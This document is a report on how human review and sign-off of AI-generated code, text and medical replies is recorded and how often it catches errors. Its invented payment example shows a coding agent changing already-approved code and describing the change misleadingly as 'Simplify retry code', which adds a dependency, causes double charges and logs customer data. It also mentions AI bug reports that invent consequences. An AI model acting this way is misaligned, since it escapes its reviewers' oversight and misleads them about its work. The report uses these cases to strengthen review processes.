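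Otherwise the assistant must write a fix, since an AI that can find a bug can nearly always fix it. It builds the fix and verifies it, either with the reproducer or by repeating the full analysis, and drops any fix that doesn't work. The fix must not add build warnings and must pass the kernel's patch checker. The assistant then commits the fix with a detailed explanation and identifies the right maintainers. It "must never send anything itself" and leaves the result for a person to review.

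The instruction about gaps, "Indicate what could not be done", requires the assistant to state explicitly if it could not build or test the fix, or could not produce a reproducer. The developers explain that maintainers currently waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes. A May 2026 proposal, the Linux kernel mailing list's *[PATCH v2 3/3] Documentation*, went further on security reports. Its instructions were to test the AI's reproducer thoroughly, to seriously question the whole report if the tool couldn't produce one, and to stick to verifiable facts, because AI-generated reports often invent theoretical consequences.

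A reproducer is a better way to verify a fix than having an AI repeat its own analysis, because a maintainer can run the reproducer, while the AI may repeat its misunderstanding. The statement of gaps also depends on the assistant reporting its failures accurately, so the person who submits the patch would do well to run the reproducer too.

The same instruction suits human signers. They can't list everything they didn't check, but they can mention anything a reader would otherwise assume they had checked. For the email box, "I did not test the Welsh form" is enough to prompt someone to test it.

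### An invented example: retries in a payment service

In a hypothetical case, an online shop's payment service sends requests to a processor, the company that charges customers' cards. Sometimes no reply arrives, so it's unclear whether the charge went through, and trying again could charge the customer twice. To avoid this, the service attaches a unique key to each payment, and the processor ignores any request whose key it has already handled.

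The service currently retries once. A developer asks a coding agent to make it retry up to five times, waiting longer before each retry. The agent writes 40 lines that create one key and reuse it for every attempt. A reviewer reads revision 4be19d and approves it.

An hour later, an automated style check flags the new code as too complicated. The agent replaces most of it with a retry library, which it adds as a dependency, and pushes revision a70c53 with the message "Simplify retry code". The library retries by rerunning the entire payment function, including the line that creates the key. Every attempt now has a new key, so the processor treats each one as a separate payment. The library also logs each failed request, including the customer's name and address.

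The reviewer's one-line approval was:

> Looks good, approved.

An adequate sign-off would have been longer:

> On 9 June I, [name], reviewed revision 4be19d against our retry specification. It may go live only for card payments through our main processor. The service retries at most five times and always reuses the same key. I simulated 30 lost replies on the processor's test system and saw no double charges; the results are attached. I checked the code for security problems and found none. The change adds no dependencies, contains no outside code that I recognised, and logs no customer details. I did not test heavy traffic or refunds. The agent may no longer push to this branch. This sign-off expires on 9 September, or earlier if the code, its dependencies or the processor's interface changes.

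| Failure | With the one-line approval | With the full sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changed the code after the review | Visible only in the tool's history | The revision going live is not 4be19d |
| The change has a new dependency | Contradicts nothing | Contradicts "adds no dependencies" |
| Customers pay twice | No test to repeat | Repeating the 30 simulations reveals it |
| The log contains names and addresses | Contradicts nothing | Contradicts "logs no customer details" |
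| Retries overload the processor on a busy day | Nobody knows whether anyone tested this | Listed as untested |
| The reviewer never ran the simulations | Nothing to check | The attached results are missing or don't match |

The full sign-off still has to be enforced. If the team has left stale approvals valid, revision a70c53 can merge under either text unless a person or a program compares the revision numbers. The ban on further pushes also has no effect until somebody removes the agent's access.

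If the team has turned on the dismissal setting, GitHub blocks the merge in both cases until there is a new approval. But the new commit is short, tidy and called "Simplify retry code", so the reviewer may well approve it again. A reviewer who wrote the one-line approval has nothing to compare the commit with, whereas the full sign-off lists claims to recheck, including one about dependencies that is now false.

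### Matching the scope to the risk

Writing the longer text might take a quarter of an hour on top of the review. That time is justified for a change that could cause a day of double charges, but not for a corrected spelling. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) reports that the average change at Google already takes about 60 minutes of its author's active attention between going out for review and being submitted. Adding 15 minutes to every change would increase that by a quarter.

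Re-approving changed code also takes time. An earlier draft of the specification, SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, did not require a new review when code changed after approval, because the "productivity hit" seemed too great for the security benefit. Version 1.2 requires one at its strictest level. AI has probably increased the work of re-approval since then. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code, and each round can produce a revision that needs approving again.

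The volume of code has also grown. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of lines in each human-submitted change at Meta roughly doubled in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

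The obvious remedy is to require more checks for riskier changes. *Beyond Code Generation* suggests that a high-risk change may need automated analysis, tests written by both people and AI, dependency and security checks, a review by the code's owner, and a trial release to a few users. A documentation change may need far fewer checks.

Somebody still has to decide which changes are risky. The 17 practitioners in the first workshop run by Heander and colleagues saw trust as the most dangerous problem in reviewing agents' work. An agent presents all its code with the same confidence, so reviewers feel obliged to read every line with equal care. Seven of the practitioners returned to design a three-level workflow. The reviewer starts with an overview of the change, moves to files and lines marked by risk, and ends with "chunks", the smallest sets of edits that work independently. It could be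 useful to sign off chunks separately, since a signer could then vouch for one and withhold approval from another.

The evidence for the design is fairly thin. Heander and colleagues discarded 54 of 97 survey responses as AI-generated. Among the remaining 43 respondents, 63% expected the tool to reduce their overall effort, but they had only watched an animated demonstration. The survey shows that developers like the idea, but not whether they would catch more mistakes with the tool.

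As part of their design, the practitioners proposed treating files that rarely change as riskier than files that change often. This rule would have failed in the payment example. A retry function might well count as risky, but many teams edit their list of dependencies every week, so the agent's new library would have looked routine.

Meta has tried risk-based review on a much larger scale. Its RADAR system scores each change on how likely it is to cause an incident in production. By default, a change written by a person or an AI can skip human review only if its score is low enough and it passes several other checks, including review by an AI. Changes made by fixed scripts that involve no AI skip both the score and the AI review, because Meta vets the script instead of each change. The default score cutoff admits the safest 5% of changes written by people, the safest 20% from most AI sources,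 and the safest 50% from approved types of AI task with a good safety record. Code that falls under US financial-reporting law is never eligible.

When Adams and colleagues wrote, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. Meta had picked these changes for being safe, so lower rates were expected, and the paper doesn't present the differences as causal estimates. The figures are good evidence that Meta can identify low-risk changes, but they don't measure how many problems a human reviewer would have caught in them.

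*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes "fast lanes" for low-risk changes, but identifies the possibility that a risky change will look safe as a potentially critical drawback. RADAR's AI reviewer treats better error handling and added logging as generally safe patterns, and the invented agent's change could look like both. RADAR's other checks, especially the exclusion of financial code, might have stopped it.

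The size of a change is no better a guide. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a model that uses simple cues, such as file types and the size of the change, to predict which agent-written pull requests will take the most work. The 20% it flags include 69% of the laborious ones. This helps reviewers plan their day, but revision a70c53 would have taken very little work to approve.

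SLSA warns against exceptions altogether. In its example, a project requires two-person review for everything except documentation, which it defines as files whose names end in ".md". An attacker submits a malicious program named "help.md", and it goes in without review. SLSA suggests removing the exception.

A team can take this warning seriously without requiring the full list for every change. A second person would still sign off on each one. For a spelling correction, the signer would name the revision and confirm that only text had changed, which takes seconds and would have exposed "help.md". The full list would apply to any change that adds a dependency or affects payments, logins or personal data, however low its risk score. These triggers are crude, but a signer can check them without relying on a prediction, and a late commit like the agent's would set one off. If half of all changes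 set off a trigger, either the team has chosen its triggers badly or its work justifies the time the full list takes.

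## What record can show that the review took place?

Even the full sign-off for the payment service depends on the reviewer's word. Anyone who later needs to know whether the review happened, such as an auditor or a team that inherits the service, has to look for evidence independent of that word.

Organisations' records of review vary widely in detail. A software tool can issue a signed record about one revision, a chief executive can sign a statement about how the company develops software in general, and a publisher can document how its editors check AI-written text. The tool's record is the most precise of the three, and probably the easiest to mistake for proof that somebody read the code.

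### A signed record about one revision

Many tools write these records in the in-toto format. The *subject* identifies the work by its hash. The *predicate type* identifies the kind of claim, such as a code review or a test run, and the *predicate* contains the details. A *signature* over the whole record lets a reader detect any later change.

This invented example covers the June payment review. It shortens the hash and omits the opening line, which gives the format version.

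```
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "payment-service",
    "digest": {"gitCommit": "4be19d..."}
  }],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:code-review:v1",
  "predicate": {
    "reviewer": "reviewer-17",
    "result": "approved",
    "date": "2026-06-09",
    "requirements": "retry specification",
    "evidence": "30 simulated lost replies",
    "expires": "2026-09-09"
  }
}
```

The tool then encodes this text and puts it in an envelope with the signature. JFrog's *Evidence Envelope*, part of the manual for a commercial package store, describes the layout, which here would be:

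```
{
  "payload": "(the record above, encoded)",
  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "signatures": [{"keyid": "review-tool", "sig": "..."}]
}
```

Only the hash ties the record to the code. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, the name is optional and programs match subjects "purely by digest" (a digest is a hash). A record may list several hashes of the same work, made with different algorithms, and one match is enough. The issuer and the reader have to agree on which algorithms to accept, because a weak one could let an attacker pass off different code as the approved version.

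The format is much less strict about content. A record may omit the predicate if the predicate type fully describes the claim, so a valid record can contain no more information than a click on "Approve". Of the five parts of a sign-off, in-toto guarantees only that the record identifies the exact work. The requirements, the evidence, the date and the reviewer's name appear only if the predicate's designer included them. In this example, the signer is the review tool, so the record is the tool's attestation that reviewer-17 approved the revision, not reviewer-17's attestation that the code works.

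### SLSA's levels and the verification summary

A signed record is only as reliable as the tool that issues it. SLSA grades the way a team manages its source code at four levels, with stricter requirements at each step:

- Level 1: the team keeps its code in a version control system, so each revision has a fixed identity.
- Level 2: the tool preserves the history of every branch and issues source provenance for each new revision.
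- Level 3: the tool continuously enforces the organisation's own rules on protected branches, for example that tests must pass before a merge.
- Level 4: the tool requires two-party review of every change to a protected branch.

Level 3 need not involve any review, because the organisation chooses the rules.

*Source provenance* consists of records of how a revision came to exist, including who contributed, when, and which rules the tool enforced. The tool has to create them as the branch changes, since a record written months later would be much less credible. SLSA leaves the format to each tool and mentions a "code review" record only as one possible kind of provenance, so the predicate in the sample above is invented.

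Outsiders would struggle to interpret every tool's provenance, so SLSA adds a *verification summary*. An authority with access to the evidence issues this short in-toto record, which lists the verifier, the time, the repository and the policy applied. It also gives a result, such as "PASSED", and the highest level the revision meets. If the tool issues no summary, the revision counts as level 0.

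The list of levels that a summary may contain stops at level 3, apparently by oversight, since two-party review is level 4. A team can add its own property, such as "ORG_SOURCE_REVIEWED", but under SLSA the organisation defines what such properties mean, so a customer would have to ask what the team means by "reviewed".

A GitHub setting that currently blocks merges without an approval does not prove that every revision on the branch was approved. An administrator may have switched the rule off last month and back on again. SLSA advises against this kind of inference because such settings are "almost impossible to get right and keep right".

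Suppose a team turned on two-party review in January, and an administrator turned it off for a weekend in May to push an urgent fix. Under SLSA, the control's history restarts with the first revision after the team turns review back on, so the team can no longer claim continuous review since January.

The weekend's code is still in the service, though. SLSA's claims don't cover revisions from before the new start, so a revision from the following Tuesday can satisfy the two-party rule while containing a payment function that only one person has ever seen. The summary also doesn't include how long the control has been running, but SLSA lists that as a possible future addition.

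### How a deployment system would check a revision

These records are most useful when a program checks them before every release. Production servers usually run a package built from the source code, so the program has to trace the package back to a revision first. For the payment service, the checks could go like this:

1. The deployment system computes the hash of the package that the team wants to release.
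2. It finds the build provenance for that hash, a signed record of which source revision the build platform used. It stops if the record is missing, if the signature is invalid or if the code came from an unexpected repository.
3. It fetches the verification summary for the revision and checks the hash, the repository and the signature against a list of verifiers the shop trusts.
4. It checks that the result is "PASSED" and that the level is at least the one the shop requires, say level 3.
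5. It looks for a review record with the same revision hash and a valid signature from the review tool. The reviewer must be on the shop's list, must not be the person who directed the coding agent, and must not have set an expiry date that has passed.
6. If every check succeeds, it releases the package and stores the records. Otherwise it blocks the release and reports which check failed.

Revision 4be19d, which the reviewer tested, passes. Revision a70c53, in which the agent swapped in the retry library, may pass the first four steps. The package was built from that revision, and the tool may have enforced all the shop's rules, which let old approvals stay valid. Revision a70c53 fails at step 5 because the only review record has the hash of 4be19d.

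Merging often creates a new revision with a new hash, even if the content is identical. The review tool then has to issue its record for the merged revision, or the system would reject code that had passed review.

### What the signed record leaves open

Suppose the reviewer also approves a70c53, again without looking at it. The tool issues a new record with the right hash, and the revision passes every step. All the records are accurate, because the reviewer did approve that revision on that date, but customers will still pay twice.

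If the tool was working, a missing record is strong evidence that the required process didn't happen. An existing record shows only that somebody using the reviewer's account approved the change, not that the reviewer read or understood the code. SLSA doesn't claim that a record can show this, and it expressly excludes code quality.

Even the narrower claim has gaps. SLSA allows an organisation to permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review; its example is Dependabot, a program that updates dependencies. Some changes at level 4 may therefore have had no reviewer, and an auditor would need the full provenance to find them. An organisation may also erase revisions to comply with legal or privacy rules, and may keep its log of the erasures private.

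As evidence of reading, a tool could record how long the reviewer had the page open. That would expose a five-second approval of 40 lines, but a reviewer could also leave the page open without reading it. Test results are more useful. SLSA lists them as another kind of provenance, and if the test system signs them, the reviewer can't easily invent them. In the payment example, a signed record of the 30 simulations on a70c53 would have shown the double charges, whether or not anyone had read the code.

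Comments about particular lines used to be fairly good evidence that somebody had read those lines. They are weaker evidence now that a reviewer can ask an AI to write the comments.

### A chief executive's statement about general practice

The US government tried a much broader kind of record, an attestation from software producers. President Biden's executive order of May 2021 led the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, to introduce the requirement in memorandum M-22-18 in September 2022. A second memorandum, M-23-16, amended the policy in June 2023.

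CISA wrote the form. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, CISA published two drafts, and at first only a chief executive or chief operating officer could sign. The final version, released in March 2024, also allowed a designated employee to sign. The producer could instead attach an assessment by an approved outside assessor, and then nobody at the company had to sign. The assessment was better evidence because the assessor had to evaluate the practices, while a signer only had to vouch for them.

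No central body checked the attestation forms. Agencies collected them, and CISA had no official role in validating them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In January 2025, days before leaving office, President Biden ordered a stronger system. It would have required software producers to send CISA machine-readable attestations with supporting material, such as a list of the software's components. CISA would have verified that the forms were complete, and the National Cyber Director would have published the results. President Trump removed these plans in June 2025 but left the existing form in place.

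The requirement ended on 23 January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05 from OMB's director, Russell Vought, entitled *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. Vought (2026) called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also objected that it had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form. They must keep an inventory of their software and hardware and develop their own policies for checking both.

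SAFECode, an industry group that promotes secure software development, disagreed about the burden. It argued that any company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already and would only have to say so. Its main complaint was that the form covered too few of the practices in NIST's framework for secure development. The group also valued having one form for the whole government, since separate requirements from each agency could take vendors' time away from security.

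SAFECode seems right about the paperwork, which CISA expected to take only a few hours. A small producer without a mature programme may have needed to do far more work before it could sign honestly, but most of that work would have been on security itself. Vought gave no figures for the burden. The point about hardware is a reason to add a hardware requirement, not to drop the software one.

The criticism that the form was "unproven" is fairer. Producers didn't have to show anything to support their statements, which made the form easy to complete but also weak evidence. Requiring supporting material, as Biden planned, would have addressed this better than abolishing the form, although a check for completeness wouldn't have established that the statements were true.

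The form had a more basic limitation for AI output, because none of the practices CISA listed was a review by a person. The closest was using "automated tools or comparable processes" to look for security vulnerabilities. A chief executive could truthfully sign the form even if a coding agent wrote the company's whole product and the company released it after an automated scan, without anyone reading the code.

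### Documentation of editorial review

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use AI to generate or alter text which they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that the text is AI-generated or altered. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

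Suppose a city's health department has an AI write a web page about staying safe in a heatwave. The page needs a label unless a competent member of staff reviews it and the department takes editorial responsibility. Readers can't tell an AI-written page that was reviewed and left unlabelled from one whose publisher ignored the law. An inspector needs the publisher's records to tell them apart.

The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) confirms that these obligations have applied since 2 August 2026. AI systems already on the market had a grace period until 2 December, but its scope was somewhat unclear. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a web page of questions and answers, seems to include the labelling of text in the grace period. The law firm Paul, Weiss limits the grace period to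 a separate duty on AI providers to mark their systems' output in machine-readable form. This difference matters only for text published between those two dates.

The exception requires an editor with relevant competence and more than a spell-check or cursory sign-off, according to Paul, Weiss's account of the Commission's guidelines. It no longer applies if an AI makes a substantive edit after the editor has finished, which is the same stale-approval problem as in the payment service. The guidelines aren't binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that the Commission intends them to shape enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

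Publishers have to keep much less evidence. The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out what its signatories should document. Media companies already subject to editorial standards may rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and must publish the contact details. They must also describe the measures and staff they have allocated to reviewing text before publication. They don't have to document individual reviews, though they may record more.

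The test in the guidelines is whether somebody competent properly reviewed a particular text, but a publisher can follow the code without keeping any record of that review. If an inspector asks about the heatwave page, the department can produce its policy and name the person responsible, but it may have no record for the page itself.

The staffing information helps show whether reviewers had enough time. If a website has two full-time editors, each working 37.5 hours a week, and publishes 300 AI-written articles a week, they have 15 minutes per article, which is tight but perhaps possible for short pieces. At 3,000 articles a week, they have 90 seconds per article, and the claim that they properly review everything is no longer believable, although the calculation doesn't show which articles they skipped.

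Bontcheva and colleagues state that the commitment must not affect media freedom or the protection of journalists' sources. That may be why they don't ask for records of each review, since a detailed log of edits could expose a source or invite officials to second-guess an editor. This concern is reasonable for newspapers but much weaker for a health department or a company's press office. These publishers could easily store the approved version with the reviewer's name and the date, then compare it with what appears on the website.

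### Which claims each record can support

| Claim | Signed record of one revision | US attestation form | Documentation under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identified reviewer approved this exact version | Yes, if the predicate identifies the reviewer | No | Only if the publisher keeps extra records |
| The version in production is the approved one | Yes, if the deployment system compares the hashes | No | No |
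| The organisation has a review process | Yes, for the period with an unbroken history | No, it covers other security practices | Yes, as a description |
| Somebody answers for the work | Identifies who approved it, not who is accountable | The company, for its practices | Yes, a named person or organisation |
| The reviewer read and understood the work | No | No | No |

Of these, only the signed record could settle a dispute about a single change. If customers complain about double charges, the shop can use the record to establish within minutes whether anyone approved a70c53, and who did. A general statement or a policy document can't establish that, even if its signer is honest. The shop also needs a policy that assigns responsibility for refunding the customers, because valid review records don't show who in the company will do it.

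None of the records supports the last claim in the table, and collecting more won't help. An auditor could instead pick some approved changes at random and ask the reviewers to explain what they checked. If one approval in ten had no real review, a random sample of 30 would include at least one such approval about 96% of the time. The auditor would still have to recognise the missing review from the reviewer's answers, which is easier a week after the approval than a year later.

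## How often do people review AI output, and how many errors do they catch?

Researchers have counted the traces that reviews leave on GitHub, surveyed reviewers about their habits, and planted errors in experiments to see who notices them. The counts cover far more work than the experiments, but only the experiments measure whether reviewers catch errors.

### Reviews on the public record

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61.4% of them. Of the 12,975 with a recorded review, 58.8% were reviewed only by AI, 10.1% only by people and 31.1% by both. Overall, 15.9% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review by a person.

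People do not appear to neglect AI-written code in particular. When Duma and colleagues compared agents with human authors in the same repositories, the difference in review rates almost disappeared. A person took part in the review of 30.1% of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones.

| | Agent-written, all popular repositories | Agent-written, shared repositories | Human-written, shared repositories | Agent-written, remaining repositories |
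|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 | 23,980 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 74.4% |
| Reviewed only by AI | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% | 15.4% |
| A person took part | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% | 10.2% |

The last column, the first minus the second, explains the discrepancy. A repository counts as shared only if the dataset also contains human-written pull requests from it, and the dataset includes only a sample of those. The remaining repositories supplied 71% of the agents' pull requests, and people rarely commented there. Many may be projects where one developer instructs an agent and merges the result, with no colleague to comment. Duma and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but the 61.4% figure probably reflects where people use agents at least as much as how they treat the agents' work.

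The similar rates in shared repositories are only partly reassuring. When nobody reviews an agent's change, it may be that no person has thought about the code, whereas someone who writes a change themselves has at least done that much.

A pull request without a recorded review may still have been reviewed. Duma and colleagues count any pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if a maintainer read every line before approving it. Their count of reviews would also leave out the colleague who tried a dozen email addresses and wrote nothing down, and a developer who read the agent's code on their own machine before the pull request existed. The counts also aren't limited to merged pull requests, so some of those that nobody reviewed may never have reached production.

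The figures can also overstate human review, because a comment that says only "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me) counts as human participation, as does a command telling an AI agent to fix something. Duma and colleagues sorted people's comments into commands to AI agents, commands to other automated tools, and everything else, using text rules that agreed with a manual check on 96.5% of 800 comments. In the shared repositories, commands to AI agents made up 25.9% of people's comments on agent-written pull requests, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones.

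People made about 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one, not counting either kind of command. They took part about equally often in both, but said less about the agents' code. This doesn't establish that they read it less carefully, because Duma and colleagues didn't adjust for the size or complexity of the changes. The counts also exclude commands to fix a particular bug, and someone who gives one must have found the bug first.

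Few projects have a written AI policy that requires human involvement. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. About three quarters of those policies, fewer than 90, required human involvement.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are much more careful than these counts suggest. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Nearly 65% said they initially trusted the correctness of AI-written code less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving it.

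| Answer | For human-written changes | For AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Approves after reasoning through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approves when tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Blocks approval if part of the change can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approves anyway and documents the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Runs or inspects tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
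| Rewrites some of the logic to verify it | 11.1% | 20.5% |

The shift away from tests makes sense if an agent wrote both the code and the tests, since it may have built the same misunderstanding into both. One respondent wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

If reviewers behaved this way everywhere, one might expect people to comment more on agents' pull requests than on human ones, but in the shared repositories they commented less. Both studies can still be right. In their survey, Rahman and colleagues asked people how they review, not how often. They also recruited some respondents from a list of people who had posted at least one review comment in projects that use agents, which excludes anyone who merges without ever commenting. The rest came from other open-source projects and LinkedIn, and people who care about review were probably more likely to answer.

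Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. The share who approve code based on their own reasoning nearly doubled for AI-written code, yet the share who check difficult logic by mentally simulating it fell from 56.4% to 46.2%. Respondents also used about as many verification methods for AI-written code (2.9 on average) as for human-written code (3.0). The survey is good evidence of what reviewers think they should do, but weaker evidence of what they do under time pressure.

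Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. If they are right about the second problem, even a careful reviewer will miss some errors.

### Detecting errors in code

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 385 participants. Each reviewed a set of code changes that included a proposed revision, a small edit like those GitHub users can accept with one click. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Some revisions were correct and others were not.

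Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistically supported effect of the label on participants' decisions and no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

Most of the survey's respondents say they trust AI-written code less, while the experiment found no clear effect among 385 people. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiment tested a label on one small revision and the survey asked about whole pull requests, where reviewers also worry about whether any person understands the change. The experiment also doesn't rule out a small effect.

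Two smaller experiments that Rahman and colleagues describe did find some effect from telling reviewers that code was machine-written. In Huang and colleagues' study, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written, although the label attributed them to an older kind of repair tool. Tang and colleagues told some of 28 students that an AI had written the code they were checking. Those students put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. Telling reviewers that an AI was involved might therefore help a little, but it would be unwise to rely on an "AI-assisted" tag to make them careful.

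The result about complexity seems more important for sign-offs. In the survey, 26.6% of those who found AI-written changes harder to approve mentioned their size and volume, and 27.2% mentioned unnecessary complexity or duplication. If agents do write more complicated changes than people, even reviewers with no bias about AI will miss more errors in the agents' changes.

Even before AI, developers often missed well-known, easily detected security vulnerabilities during review, according to earlier research described by Çalikli and Bacchelli. The fair comparison for review of AI-written code is therefore ordinary human code review, with its existing error rate.

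### Doctors and planted errors

The clearest numbers on missed errors come from medicine. Many health systems let patients message their doctor through an online patient portal, and some now use AI to draft the replies. The doctor reads the draft, edits it if necessary and sends it, which amounts to a sign-off.

In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors fixed errors in AI-drafted replies to patients before "sending" them. According to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors.

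On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the four erroneous drafts. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 doctors, and only one doctor dealt with them all. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) adds that the errors were either factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, and that doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without changing a word. That is seven to nine doctors per draft, while 13 to 15 missed the error. So for each erroneous draft, between four and eight doctors edited the text and still left the error in. A log would show that these doctors had worked on the message, and an auditor might reasonably take the edits as a sign of careful review.

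Omissions are probably harder to catch than inaccuracies. A doctor can notice a wrong dose when reading a draft, but if the draft fails to tell a patient to go to hospital, every sentence in it may be true, and the doctor has to think of the missing advice independently.

The study is small, and a different set of four errors could have given a very different rate. The doctors were handling simulated messages, so no real patients were at risk. No comparison group wrote replies from scratch, so it isn't clear how many of the same omissions busy doctors would have made unaided. The catch rate of one third is best treated as a warning that review can fail most of the time, not as an estimate for other hospitals, let alone for software.

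Clinicians often edit AI-drafted replies to patients or don't use them at all. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) tracked 75 health professionals through a New York health system's logs from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that their overall use of the drafts was 19.4%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in real-world pilots, where clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

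However, low use of the drafts doesn't mean that doctors are catching the errors. In New York, the system drafted replies even to the 80% of messages that never received a response, so many drafts went unused because nobody needed them. Doctors are also most likely to use the drafts that look right to them, and some of these may contain convincing errors.

More recent work suggests that reviewers still have many errors to catch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes how researchers there analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors and compared AI-generated replies with real ones. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), the drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, said that AI "can sound like a doctor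 but not think like one", and a hurried reader will miss that kind of mistake. The study didn't measure how many errors doctors caught.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to the review article *Augmentation or erosion?*, and later found it among doctors using software that helps with clinical decisions.

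In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
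|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Under the common policy of requiring a senior signature, the signer may therefore catch more errors than a junior one would and still miss most of them.

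The table somewhat exaggerates the harm because it compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading. Right suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. The experimenters also supplied the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong, so the study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real product misleads them.

Even reviewers who aren't lazy can develop automation bias. When suggestions are usually right, accepting them quickly is a sensible way to save time, and reviewers get little practice at disagreeing. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that text-generating AI may worsen this bias because its fluent, assured language can convey more confidence than the content deserves. This is plausible, but the article found no study that tested it directly.

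Automation bias may not be why the doctors in the messaging study missed errors. They may have been rushing, or they may not have known the right answer. The term itself may also be misleading. If participants in the experiment by Singh and colleagues accept wrong revisions about as often from a person as from an AI, part of the problem may be having a ready-made answer, whoever wrote it.

A radiologist can guard against this by rating the image before looking at the suggestion. A code reviewer can't quite do the same, because the AI's answer is the thing under review, but they can work out what the change should do before opening it. For the email box, the colleague could first write down ten addresses that the form must accept and ten that it must reject. They are more likely to include an address with a plus sign if they write the list before reading code that ignores plus signs. Rewriting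 part of the logic, as a fifth of Rahman and colleagues' respondents say they do, serves a similar purpose but takes more work.

### How much faulty work gets signed off

Suppose a share *d* of an AI's outputs is faulty, and review catches a share *c* of the faulty ones. The share of all outputs that people sign off with a fault still in them, or the *escape rate*, is then:

escape rate = *d* × (1 − *c*)

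If a clinic's AI drafts 1,000 replies and 50 of them (5%) are faulty, doctors who catch a third of the faulty ones, as in the simulation, would send about 33, compared with five if they caught 90%.

The formula assumes that somebody reviews every output. If people review only a share *r*, chosen without regard to risk, it becomes:

escape rate = *d* × (1 − *r* × *c*)

Suppose 10% of a project's changes are faulty and people review 30% of all changes, a figure borrowed from the shared GitHub repositories for illustration. If reviewers catch 60% of the faults in the changes they review, 8.2% of all changes go in faulty. Even perfect reviewers would only reduce that to 7%, because 70% of changes go unreviewed. Such a team would gain more by reviewing more changes, or by choosing the riskiest ones to review, than by training reviewers to be more thorough.

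As models improve, *d* keeps falling, but *c* may fall with it, leaving as many faults in production as before. Suppose a new model halves the share of faulty changes from 10% to 5%. The remaining faults are subtler and reviewers have learned to expect good work, so their catch rate drops from 60% to 20%. The escape rate was 10% × 0.4, or 4%, and is now 5% × 0.8, which is also 4%. If *d* became low enough, the catch rate would hardly matter.

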